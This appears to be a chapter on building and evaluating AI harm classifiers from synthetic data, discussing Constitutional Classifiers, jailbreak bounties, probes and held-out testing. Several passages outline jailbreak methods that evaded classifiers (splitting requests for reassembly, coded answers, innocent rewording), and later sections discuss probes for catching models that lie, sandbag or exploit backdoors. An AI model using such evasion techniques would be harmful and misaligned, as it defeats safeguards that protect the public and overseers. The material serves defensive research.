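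The fourth step is a form of alteration, so the changed attack must still work, as with altered malware. When Sharma and colleagues made test prompts this way, they gave each altered request to a helpful-only model and discarded the request if the answer no longer resembled the answer to the original question.

A builder could instead give a strong model the policy as instructions. Sharma and colleagues tried that with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including a version with 32 worked examples in the prompt. Classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku caught more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. They worked best when Anthropic started from a version of Haiku trained only to predict text, probably because versions with further training had already learned ideas about harm that conflicted with the constitution. For example, a model that treats all talk of explosives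 as harmful has to unlearn that before it can single out chemical weapons.

### Two systems and their results

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable, and refusing that much would help any system withstand attacks.

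The next system covered only chemical weapons and had a much larger harmless list, more training data, more kinds of variation and new thresholds. The classifiers reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary on the company's website, notes that this rise was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

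The drop from 44% to 0.38 points is not a direct comparison, because the second system covered a narrower subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, still far below 44%. The attackers' old prompts also succeeded less often against this version than against the prototype, though nobody had designed them to beat it.

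A 4.4% success rate is also less safe than it sounds when the attacker can keep trying. Someone who drew 50 prompts at random from the test would have about a 90% chance of at least one working. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who tried, four got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. It took until the sixth day, and the participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

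### The held-out jailbreaks

To test whether the classifiers had learned more than the disguises in their training data, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used only techniques and text changes absent from the training pipeline. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. The whole synthetic test had 10,000 prompts, according to Anthropic's summary, but the paper describes the attempts behind the 4.4% headline result as held-out, so it isn't clear exactly how much of that result is based on new techniques.

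The test is more demanding than a random split, but it holds out the disguise and not the subject. Every attempt hides one of ten questions about chemical weapons, which the constitution covers thoroughly, so the test can't show how well the classifier handles a harm that the constitution omits.

Sharma and colleagues also chose the classifiers' thresholds partly using the jailbreak data. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that choosing SMOTE's settings on test data made it look better than it was. Choosing two thresholds this way allows less bias than choosing many settings, but the estimate is probably still a little optimistic.

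The test is weaker for the classifier that reads answers, because a new disguise changes the request but may leave the answer looking like any other answer about chemical weapons. This classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suspect that some of the new disguises made Claude write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

### Why harmless examples catch more attacks

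Sharma and colleagues' most useful finding for other builders is that including examples generated from the harmless list in the classifiers' training data raised robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%.

Harmless training examples help a classifier catch attacks by letting the operator lower the threshold for flagging. Suppose a classifier gives ordinary school chemistry questions a score of 0.7 because it was trained on few of them. To avoid flagging schoolchildren, the operator has to set the threshold above 0.7, and a disguised attack that scores 0.6 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the school questions to 0.2, the operator can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the attack, which still scores 0.6.

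The contractors' benign pool stayed in the training data throughout this experiment, so a general supply of harmless text was no substitute. The classifier may have learned a shortcut, as happens with simulated network traffic. If a model writes all the harmful examples and people write all the harmless ones, the classifier can learn to tell machine-written text from human text. Harmless examples from the same generator remove that clue. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They explain the result by saying that the examples show the classifier where the boundary lies, and both explanations could be true. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless topics also made the classifiers worse, although two of the groups contain no chemistry.

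The classifiers still wrongly flagged some harmless questions close to the boundary. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains questions for graduate students. In real conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% of requests on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. Refusals therefore rose much more for chemists than the average rise of 0.38 points.

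Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on hard questions mostly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness. The harmless list may also have contributed, since most of its chemistry is about kitchens, schools and factories.

### Quantity, variety and noise

More training data made the classifiers more robust, and more kinds of variation generally did too. But more data helped only when the examples were good. Sharma and colleagues found this when they automated red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to write new attacks, often spread over several turns of a conversation.

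Training on every attack that produced a harmful answer made the classifiers refuse too much. Many of the attacks had drifted from the original question, so Claude's answer was loosely harmful but useless to the attacker. Sharma and colleagues then kept an attack only if the answer overlapped enough with what a helpful-only model said when asked the question directly. They balanced these attacks with harmless questions about the same dangerous subject, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together they made up less than 2% of the training data.

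This material improved the prototype. The developers left it out of the chemical-weapons system because the supposedly harmless questions came too close to the constitution's harmful categories and made the labels noisy. Whether synthetic examples help therefore depends on the policy they are meant to illustrate, so a builder who changes the policy should test the old examples again.

### Attacks that neither classifier could see

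By the time Anthropic built a successor to the pair of classifiers, testers had found two ways around them. They could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and have Claude reassemble it, or have Claude answer in disguised language that made sense only to someone who had read the request. In both cases, the request and the answer could each look harmless on their own.

More synthetic requests and answers of the same form would not have fixed this. If an answer about "food flavourings" is identical to one that a cook might receive, no label based on that answer alone can be right in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires connecting the request to the answer, and each classifier was given only one of them.

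Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They used the old request classifier for this without any special training, because it had already learned to recognise suspicious material and only needed the rest of the conversation as input.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, because it used a larger model to check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues then built a two-stage system to cut the cost. In the final version, a probe, which reads Claude's internal activations, checks every exchange at almost no extra cost. It sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities:

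z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only passes cases on to the second stage. The second stage decides using both scores, which works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

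| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

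The vulnerability rate halves from the first row to the second, but the numbers of jailbreaks are tiny. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a one in four chance of a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier. For the first and last rows, the chance is about one in seven. Anthropic also changed the rewards and some of the questions between campaigns. A stronger reason to believe in the improvement is that reading both texts closes a known gap. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the fourth in about 1,700 hours.

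The final system clearly costs less, but the fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic describes the final system's rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two systems had different constitutions and thresholds. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, the drop is about a third. The 0.05% also counts everything the system flagged, including any real attacks it caught during its month on live traffic.

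### Labels for whole conversations

Synthetic labels caused a difficulty in training a probe, because the pipeline labels a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score after every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns to weapons, a standard training method would pull the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because it appears once with each label.

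Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the tokens. They first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't raise an alarm. If z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, the weight of that token's error in training is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens that receive a score, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If three points in a harmful conversation have scores of −3, −2 and 4, their weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. Nearly all the training signal goes to the point that looks harmful, and the harmless opening can keep its low score. In a harmless conversation, the same rule concentrates on the probe's worst false alarm.

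The probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges, whereas more data did help the full classifiers in the earlier result. A linear probe has far fewer weights to fit, so it needs less data.

### Rewriting the policy for Claude Fable 5

A written policy lets developers change how a classifier handles thousands of cases at once. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions because it thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. When the classifier flagged a question, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answered instead. People who wanted to understand a lab result were repeatedly sent to this fallback model.

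Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution over several weeks and spelled out the benign uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts. They then generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the training data had been hand-labelled conversations, someone would have had to relabel every case that the new policy treated differently.

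Much of the 85% comes from a change in what Anthropic wanted to block. It initially chose to block nearly everything, so many of the old fallbacks were correct under that policy. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more attacks through. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, which leaves Fable 5 of little use to professional biologists. Rewording the constitution can't fully fix this, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may need to grow the same pathogen and ask the same question about it.

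### A nuclear classifier that neither side could test on real data

Anthropic developed another classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used synthetic examples that both could read.

NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

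Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones out of roughly 300. A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have an underlying false-positive rate of nearly 4%. Because real attacks are rare, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber them. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions.

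Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic cleared these conversations with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together. The synthetic prompts had been either clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

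Anthropic says the classifier worked well in use, but it published no detection or false-positive rates for real traffic. As an example of success, it reports that the classifier caught the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is a better test than prompts written to test the classifier, though it still involved testers rather than real attackers.

### Two systems that removed their synthetic data

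Training the same classifier without synthetic examples is the clearest way to measure what they contribute. Roblox, the online games company, did this for Roblox Guard 1.0, which checks both requests and answers. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gave a language model the company's content policy and asked it to write requests that might get around the rules. Three other models wrote answers, and further models labelled the results. About 174,000 of the 384,000 training examples came from this process and the rest from public collections.

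| Test | F1 with synthetic data | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own policy test | 79.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 70.3% | 49.2% |
| WildGuard, answers | 80.6% | 68.3% |
| XSTest | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Toxic Chat | 79.1% | 74.8% |
| BeaverTails | 87.3% | 85.3% |

The gain was huge on Roblox's own test and small on several public ones. Roblox's policy forbids things that most public collections don't cover, such as asking other players for donations or directing them to another website. Without the synthetic data, the classifier had no examples of violations of many of these rules. The experiment shows that generated examples can teach a classifier a company's own definitions when no real examples exist. It provides less evidence on whether they help with attacks on rules that real data already covers.

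People wrote the Roblox test's prompts and experts labelled the answers, so the classifier couldn't do well merely by recognising its generator's style. But those people were testers too, and several categories have five examples or fewer. The classifier could fail completely on any of these categories without it showing in the average.

The second system is much smaller. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a Polish safety classifier with five categories, from hate to self-harm. Most of the available Polish training text consisted of statements, such as abusive comments, but people usually give chatbots instructions. The researchers therefore generated examples phrased as instructions. These made up only 5% of the 26,000 training texts, but removing them lowered the average F1 across categories by 16.2 points, from 0.633 to 0.472, on a test of 520 Polish prompts. None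 of the nine other single changes they tested made as large a difference.

However, they had written the synthetic examples to match the style of that test and used it to choose their final model. A fairer check used a translated collection in which about half the prompts wrap the request in role play or fiction. Baszta's F1 was 1.9 points lower on those prompts than on the plain ones, while the F1 of Sójka, a rival whose data volunteers had helped to label, was 8.7 points lower. This suggests that what Baszta learned about instructions carried over to other prompts, though the difference between the two systems is only borderline significant.

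Results were very different on real posts from the Polish site Wykop.pl, where Baszta flagged 85.5% of the posts that moderators had left up and Sójka flagged 23.0%. At the same thresholds, Baszta flagged 5.5% of genuinely safe text. Górski and colleagues explain that the forum posts are full of swearing and insults, which Baszta is designed to flag and the moderators tolerate. Synthetic examples were too small a part of the training data to be the only cause. But a builder who had seen only the test of 520 prompts, almost all of them harmful, would not have known that Baszta flags so many posts that moderators allow.

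Górski and colleagues also had trouble with their generator, a commercial model whose provider's filter blocked about 90% of their requests for self-harm examples. They combined verbs, targets and contexts in fixed templates rather than try to get around the filter, which gave them many examples but few kinds of sentence. Anyone who generates harmful text with somebody else's model will face such filters, which will usually be strictest for the harms that matter most. *UniGuard* (2026), a study of classifiers for chatbots and agents, used an uncensored model for this reason. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) points out a legal obstacle as well, since many models' licences forbid using their output to train other models.

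### Faults in machine-written examples

Attacks written by one generator will share its patterns of phrasing, length and layout. The usual defence is to make the harmless examples as similar to the attacks as possible. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a classifier for AI agents, has its generators write pairs of similarly worded examples, one risky and one harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier that also works from a constitution, builds harmless requests that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent. This stops the classifier from relying on style or single words, but it doesn't teach the classifier how real attackers write, with their typos, slang and half-finished sentences. Using several generators, as Roblox did for its answers, adds variety, though models trained on similar text may well share many patterns.

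Synthetic attacks also tend to state their purpose too openly. If builders ask a model for a request that breaks the rule against identity theft, it may well write one that mentions identity theft. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined two standard collections of harmful requests and found far too many phrases that openly signal harm. Even unskilled criminals rarely use such phrases, but a classifier can score well on these collections by learning them. In Anthropic's bounty programme, some of the most successful participants reworded a harmful question until it sounded innocent. The procurement requests from Moscow in Anthropic's September collection sounded innocent without any rewording.

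Wrong labels are most common near the boundary between harmful and harmless, where examples are most useful. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* points out that a model asked for an "unsafe" example follows the definition of unsafe it learned in training. The builder's policy may define it differently. Checking the labels with another model helps, but that model makes mistakes too. Nandwana and colleagues used GPT-4o as a reference for their labelling models, and compared with human experts it had a recall of 90.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.3%. At those rates, if it labelled 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, about 93 of the 997 it called harmful would be harmless. The share of wrong labels is probably higher among difficult cases.

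In *BARRED* (2026), one part of the system breaks the subject into dimensions and generates borderline cases across them. Several models then debate whether each label is right. Small classifiers trained on the results matched or beat much larger models on four tasks, and removing either the dimensions or the debate made the training data worse. Debate can correct careless labels, but cases that the policy leaves open have to go back to the people who wrote it.

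Builders can count the examples in each category and generate more where there are too few, but the counts won't reveal a harm that nobody listed. The list of harmless topics can have gaps too, and one that includes nuclear energy, medicine and policy may leave out the evening news. The examples may also be missing some forms. Anthropic's constitution covered the right subjects, but the company's first classifiers still missed attacks that spread the evidence across a request and its answer. *UniGuard* generates long conversations and records of agents at work to cover more forms, but it warns that they may not represent the complexity of real systems. Someone has to think of each form before a model can generate it, and in Anthropic's case, people trying to break the classifiers thought of the missing ones.

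## Testing whether synthetic examples match real attacks

Nobody can tell whether synthetic attacks resemble real ones just by reading them. Real attacks can settle the question, but they are rare, and each one loses most of its value as a test once it has influenced the training data. Builders should therefore set real attacks aside first, then check whether a model can tell the synthetic attacks from the real ones, then leave out whole attack families and sources, and only then compare classifiers trained with and without the synthetic examples.

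### Set real attacks aside before generating anything

Suppose a bank has 40 known frauds, makes 25 variants of each, and splits all 1,040 records at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Nearly every fraud in the test set will have about 20 variants in the training set, so the classifier only has to recognise near-copies. Many published applications of SMOTE contain this mistake.

The bank should first split the real frauds into training and test sets, then generate synthetic examples only from the training set. Related frauds also have to stay in the same set. If one gang carried out twelve of the frauds with the same script, all twelve belong together. Alfano and colleagues did this with their probe for cyber misuse, whose 6,282 test conversations fall into 3,619 groups of related conversations. This is easiest if builders record which real examples they used to make each synthetic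 one. A SMOTE point is made from two real examples, and neither may be in the test set.

Public prompt collections can also overlap unexpectedly. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared 18 of them and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across collections, all of them harmless. Test cases can leak through people too, because anyone who writes the constitution after reading the test attacks will probably cover them, as Górski and colleagues did when they matched their synthetic examples to the style of their test.

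If the attacks are dated, the newest should go into the test set. With only ten attacks, a single split wastes too many, so builders can leave out one group, generate synthetic examples from the rest, train the classifier, test it on the missing group, and repeat for each group. They have to regenerate the examples every time. Builders who generate examples from a constitution or a simulator don't need known attacks as raw material, so they can keep nearly all their real attacks for testing.

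Someone should also check the test labels by hand, which takes an afternoon for a few dozen attacks. A test labelled by the model that labelled the training data partly measures agreement with that model. The same language-model judge labelled all of Alfano and colleagues' training and test conversations. At the looser of two alarm settings, their probe flagged 21.0% of the supposedly harmless passages in harmful conversations, and when the researchers read those passages, many appeared harmful.

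### Can a model tell synthetic attacks from real ones?

The next test is to train a second model to tell real attacks from synthetic ones, using equal numbers of each. A GAN's discriminator does the same job during training, but here an independent model does it afterwards. Builders measure this model's accuracy on examples it hasn't seen. If its accuracy is no better than 50%, it has found no difference between the real and synthetic attacks.

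The best accuracy that any such model could reach is

½ + ½·D,

where D is the total variation distance between the two groups. It is the largest gap one could find between the share of real attacks and the share of synthetic attacks that have some property. If 30% of the real attacks contain a typing error and 10% of the synthetic ones do, D is at least 0.2, and a good model should reach at least 60%.

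A result near 50% is also only weak evidence that the synthetic examples match real attacks. Suppose the generator never produces one family that makes up 5% of real attacks, but its examples otherwise match perfectly. Then D is 0.05, and by the formula even the best possible model is right only 52.5% of the time. Telling 52.5% from 50% with any confidence takes about 1,600 test cases, half of them real attacks. With 30 real and 30 synthetic cases, any accuracy between about 37% and 63% is consistent with guessing. Near-copies of the real attacks would also pass this test, although they add nothing to the training data.

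A model trained to tell synthetic attacks from real ones is usually very accurate, but this doesn't necessarily mean the generator is at fault. Fomin trained a model to identify which collection a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. People wrote many of those prompts, so a model can also easily tell one human collection from another. Builders should therefore run the same test on two batches of real attacks from different sources. If a model separates those just as easily, the synthetic attacks may differ from real ones no more than real attacks from different sources differ from each other.

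Differences between synthetic and outside text may also be harmless. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on text written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside data sets. The synthetic texts averaged 99 tokens, while averages for the outside sets ranged from 23 to 804, and word frequencies also differed greatly. A model could easily have told the two kinds of text apart, yet the probes still ranked the outside cases well, with a mean AUC of about 0.92.

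A difference between synthetic and real attacks makes the classifier worse when it also separates attacks from harmless cases in the training data. For example, if a language model wrote only the attacks, the classifier can learn to flag signs of machine writing. To check for this, developers can have the generator rewrite some real harmless messages without changing their meaning. If the classifier flags the rewritten versions more often than the originals, it has learned to treat the generator's style as a sign of an attack.

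Builders can remove some clues, such as length, by matching the two classes on them, but other clues are part of the attack. Before training an attack classifier, Fomin removed the 16 directions in a model's activations that best identified which collection an example came from. On collections left out of training, accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall. It rose by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails and fell by 34.4 points on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools.

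### Leave out one family or one source at a time

A random split measures how well a classifier recognises examples like those it trained on. Builders can test how it handles an unfamiliar kind of attack by removing one attack family from training and testing on that family. They have to remove its real cases, its synthetic examples and any lines in the constitution that describe it. The held-out test of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers was less demanding, because it left disguises out of training but kept the subject. The held-out family must also differ from the others in more than its label, since Flood found near-identical connections under several family labels in one network benchmark.

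The same procedure works for data sources. Fomin's 18 collections contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in emails or other material an AI system reads. Fomin trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to classify the prompts. Its AUC was 0.996 with repeated random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each collection in turn for testing. Across four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

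Six of the collections came with an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy with and without the rest of the collection in training (the two columns use different samples):

| Collection | Contents | In training | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
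| Enron | Ordinary office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row shows why tests should hold out harmless sources too. A probe that had never trained on those emails flagged 17% of them.

Part of the loss in accuracy arises because six of the collections contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the collection. This can't explain all of the loss, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five collections that contain both. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small collections more weight, and none changed accuracy on left-out collections by more than two points.

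Recall varied widely between sources. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks through software tools, it caught 98.9% with Llama's activations and none with those of Qwen-3.5-2B, another small model. Leaving out a single source can also be too easy a test if a similar source stays in the training data. When Fomin removed AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on them fell from 71% to 45%. For prompt injections, removing all three collections at once made almost no difference to average recall.

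The overall AUC may exaggerate the loss a little. It pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers whose best thresholds varied widely, so a 0.6 from one may not mean the same as a 0.6 from another. Because of this variation, the per-collection accuracies also depend on the fixed threshold of 0.5. The study measures only how the probe performs on unfamiliar collections, and an attacker trying to evade it might succeed much more often.

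Gaps in a classifier's examples affect recall and false positives separately. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, found one detector that missed most attacks in computer code but raised few false alarms, and another that caught the attacks in code but flagged too many harmless legal texts. Neither problem was visible in a single F1 score. A third detector flagged 92% of harmless texts when they began with text that resembled an instruction.

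### Probes that lost nearly everything

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report an even larger drop in accuracy in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven language models, using one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on more examples from the same two collections, but fell by 15 to 99 points on new data, according to the paper's summary. In the individual results, it fell by 56 to 99 points on new harmful collections but by only 4 to 21 points on a new harmless one. So the probes mostly classified unfamiliar text as harmless, and one caught none of the HarmBench requests.

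To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the rest of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes got only 8% to 37% of these harmless questions right and flagged the rest. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On the original data, a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes.

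When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless bread questions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the probes had relied on phrasing. It's weaker evidence than it looks, because probes that call unfamiliar text harmless would classify reworded harmless questions correctly whatever they had learned. Rewording the original harmful questions as well would be a better test.

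Training on a single source for each class made the collapse likely. The figures are also accuracies at a fixed threshold, so some probes may have ranked harmful requests fairly well but given all new text lower scores. Fomin's probes, which were trained on many collections, did better on the same kind of material. The information was also present in the models, since three of them were right at least 96% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a request was safe.

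### Compare training on synthetic data, real data and both

The most direct test is to train three versions of the same classifier, one on synthetic attacks, one on real attacks, and one on both. Everything else stays the same, including the harmless examples and the allowed false-positive rate, and the test attacks are always real. The synthetic-only version gives some idea of how the classifier would perform on an attack family with no real training examples.

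McKenzie and colleagues ran this comparison on a broader subject than attacks. Their probes are meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. They generated about 8,000 synthetic texts. Their six outside datasets included medical notes, social-media posts and conversations with harmful requests, though one of the six, on tool use, was itself synthetic. They took a probe trained on the synthetic texts and continued training it on a few examples from the outside sets. As few as 32 examples clearly improved it. With 256, it still beat a probe trained only on the outside examples, though by a smaller margin than with fewer examples.

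That is good evidence for using both kinds of data. Training on the synthetic texts first worked slightly better than mixing the two from the start. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from both, which makes the test easier than real traffic. Reviewers who checked some of the labels by hand agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

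Alfano and colleagues trained on a mixture throughout, but their results for each source show why the test attacks should be real. They set the probe's thresholds to flag 1% or 5% of harmless validation conversations and then applied them unchanged:

| Source of test conversations | Harmful caught, 1% setting | Harmful caught, 5% setting | Harmless flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
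| Deployment | 72.7% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan (red-teaming company) | 77.0% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake (data vendor) | 93.2% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

At the stricter setting, a builder who tested only on the synthetic campaign would expect to miss 8% of harmful conversations but would miss 27% of those from deployment. The looser setting narrows this gap but more than doubles the difference in false alarms. The deployment conversations are also an imperfect measure of real attacks, because a language model was used to label which ones were harmful, and some of the users may have been curious or testing the system.

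Small test sets make these comparisons hard to settle. Suppose the classifier trained on both kinds of data catches 27 of 30 real attacks and the one trained only on real data catches 24. If they disagree on only three attacks, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in four. Even when every disagreement favors the same classifier, there must be at least six for the result to pass the usual 5% test.

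### Why some classifiers transfer and others don't

McKenzie and colleagues' probes generalised much better than Wang and colleagues' probes, although both read the same sort of internal activations. The most likely reason is how the training data was made. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their texts in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same tone, language, style and approximate length, so none of those features could predict the label. Their first attempts had relied too much on giveaway words, so they also removed texts that a word-counting classifier could label too easily.

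Some giveaways remained. The probe gave a high-stakes rating to a question about leaving through the emergency exit with a food delivery, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss a request about "responsible money laundering".

The two studies also used different measures, so the contrast between their results is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. Despite an AUC of 0.92, McKenzie's best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best language model tested caught 55%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's paper on misuse probes for its Gemini models, also concludes that new kinds of data remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

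Another possible reason for failure is specific to probes. The monitored model often didn't write the synthetic training text, and its activations may differ between reading a harmful answer and writing one. *Coup probes* discusses an extreme case, in which the probe has to catch the model doing something catastrophic, such as writing and exploiting a backdoor. Nobody has real examples, so the post proposes having people write synthetic ones. In its toy experiments, probes trained on harmful text that the model would never have written still worked on harmful text written by a jailbroken model.

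*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost when a monitor never sees the original activations. The monitors had to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. They used activations from the model's original run, from a run in which the model reread the same exchange in a different format, or from a run in which it reread a paraphrase. Across four models, the original run gave AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, reformatted text was at most about 0.01 or 0.02 lower, and paraphrased text gave 0.87 to 0.91. Changing the words therefore lowered AUC much more than losing the original run did. Each monitor was trained and tested on the same kind of text, so the experiment shows that the information is still present when the model rereads the exchange, but not whether a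 monitor trained on one kind of text would work on another.

A classifier trained on text that the model wrote itself can still fail on new types of example. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples by putting models under pressure to contradict their earlier answers. They trained each model to detect its own lies, using half of the types of lie, and tested it on the other half. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the left-out types, barely better than asking the untrained model. Training on a more varied mixture didn't help.

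The similarity between two types of lie did predict whether a detector trained on one would catch the other. A detector trained on models that denied an ability in one task worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, because both claimed to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies failed on role play. The labels are a problem here too, since a stricter check changed about a quarter of them and some supposed lies may have been confusion, but the overall pattern matches that of the harm classifiers. A family left out of training is easier to catch when it resembles something in the training data, and a shared category name like "lie" or "jailbreak" is a poor guide to whether it does.

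### How a change in the mix of attacks can halve recall

Testing each family separately gives a list of recalls. Overall recall is their average, weighted by how common each family is:

recall = Σ (share of family × recall on family).

For example, a bank's classifier might be very good at detecting purchases with stolen cards, good at detecting account takeovers, and bad at detecting scams that persuade customers to pay. The last two columns show what happens if the criminals switch to scams and the classifier stays the same.

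| Family | Recall | Share now | Adds to recall | Share later | Adds to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cards | 98% | 70% | 68.6 points | 30% | 29.4 points |
| Takeovers | 90% | 25% | 22.5 points | 10% | 9.0 points |
| Scams | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points | 60% | 6.0 points |
| Overall | | | 91.6% | | 44.4% |

The criminals have a strong reason to switch to scams, since the classifier catches 98% of their attempts with stolen cards and only 10% of their scams. If they all switched, recall would fall to 10%. A blind spot that barely lowers recall in this year's test can therefore make the classifier miss most attacks later.

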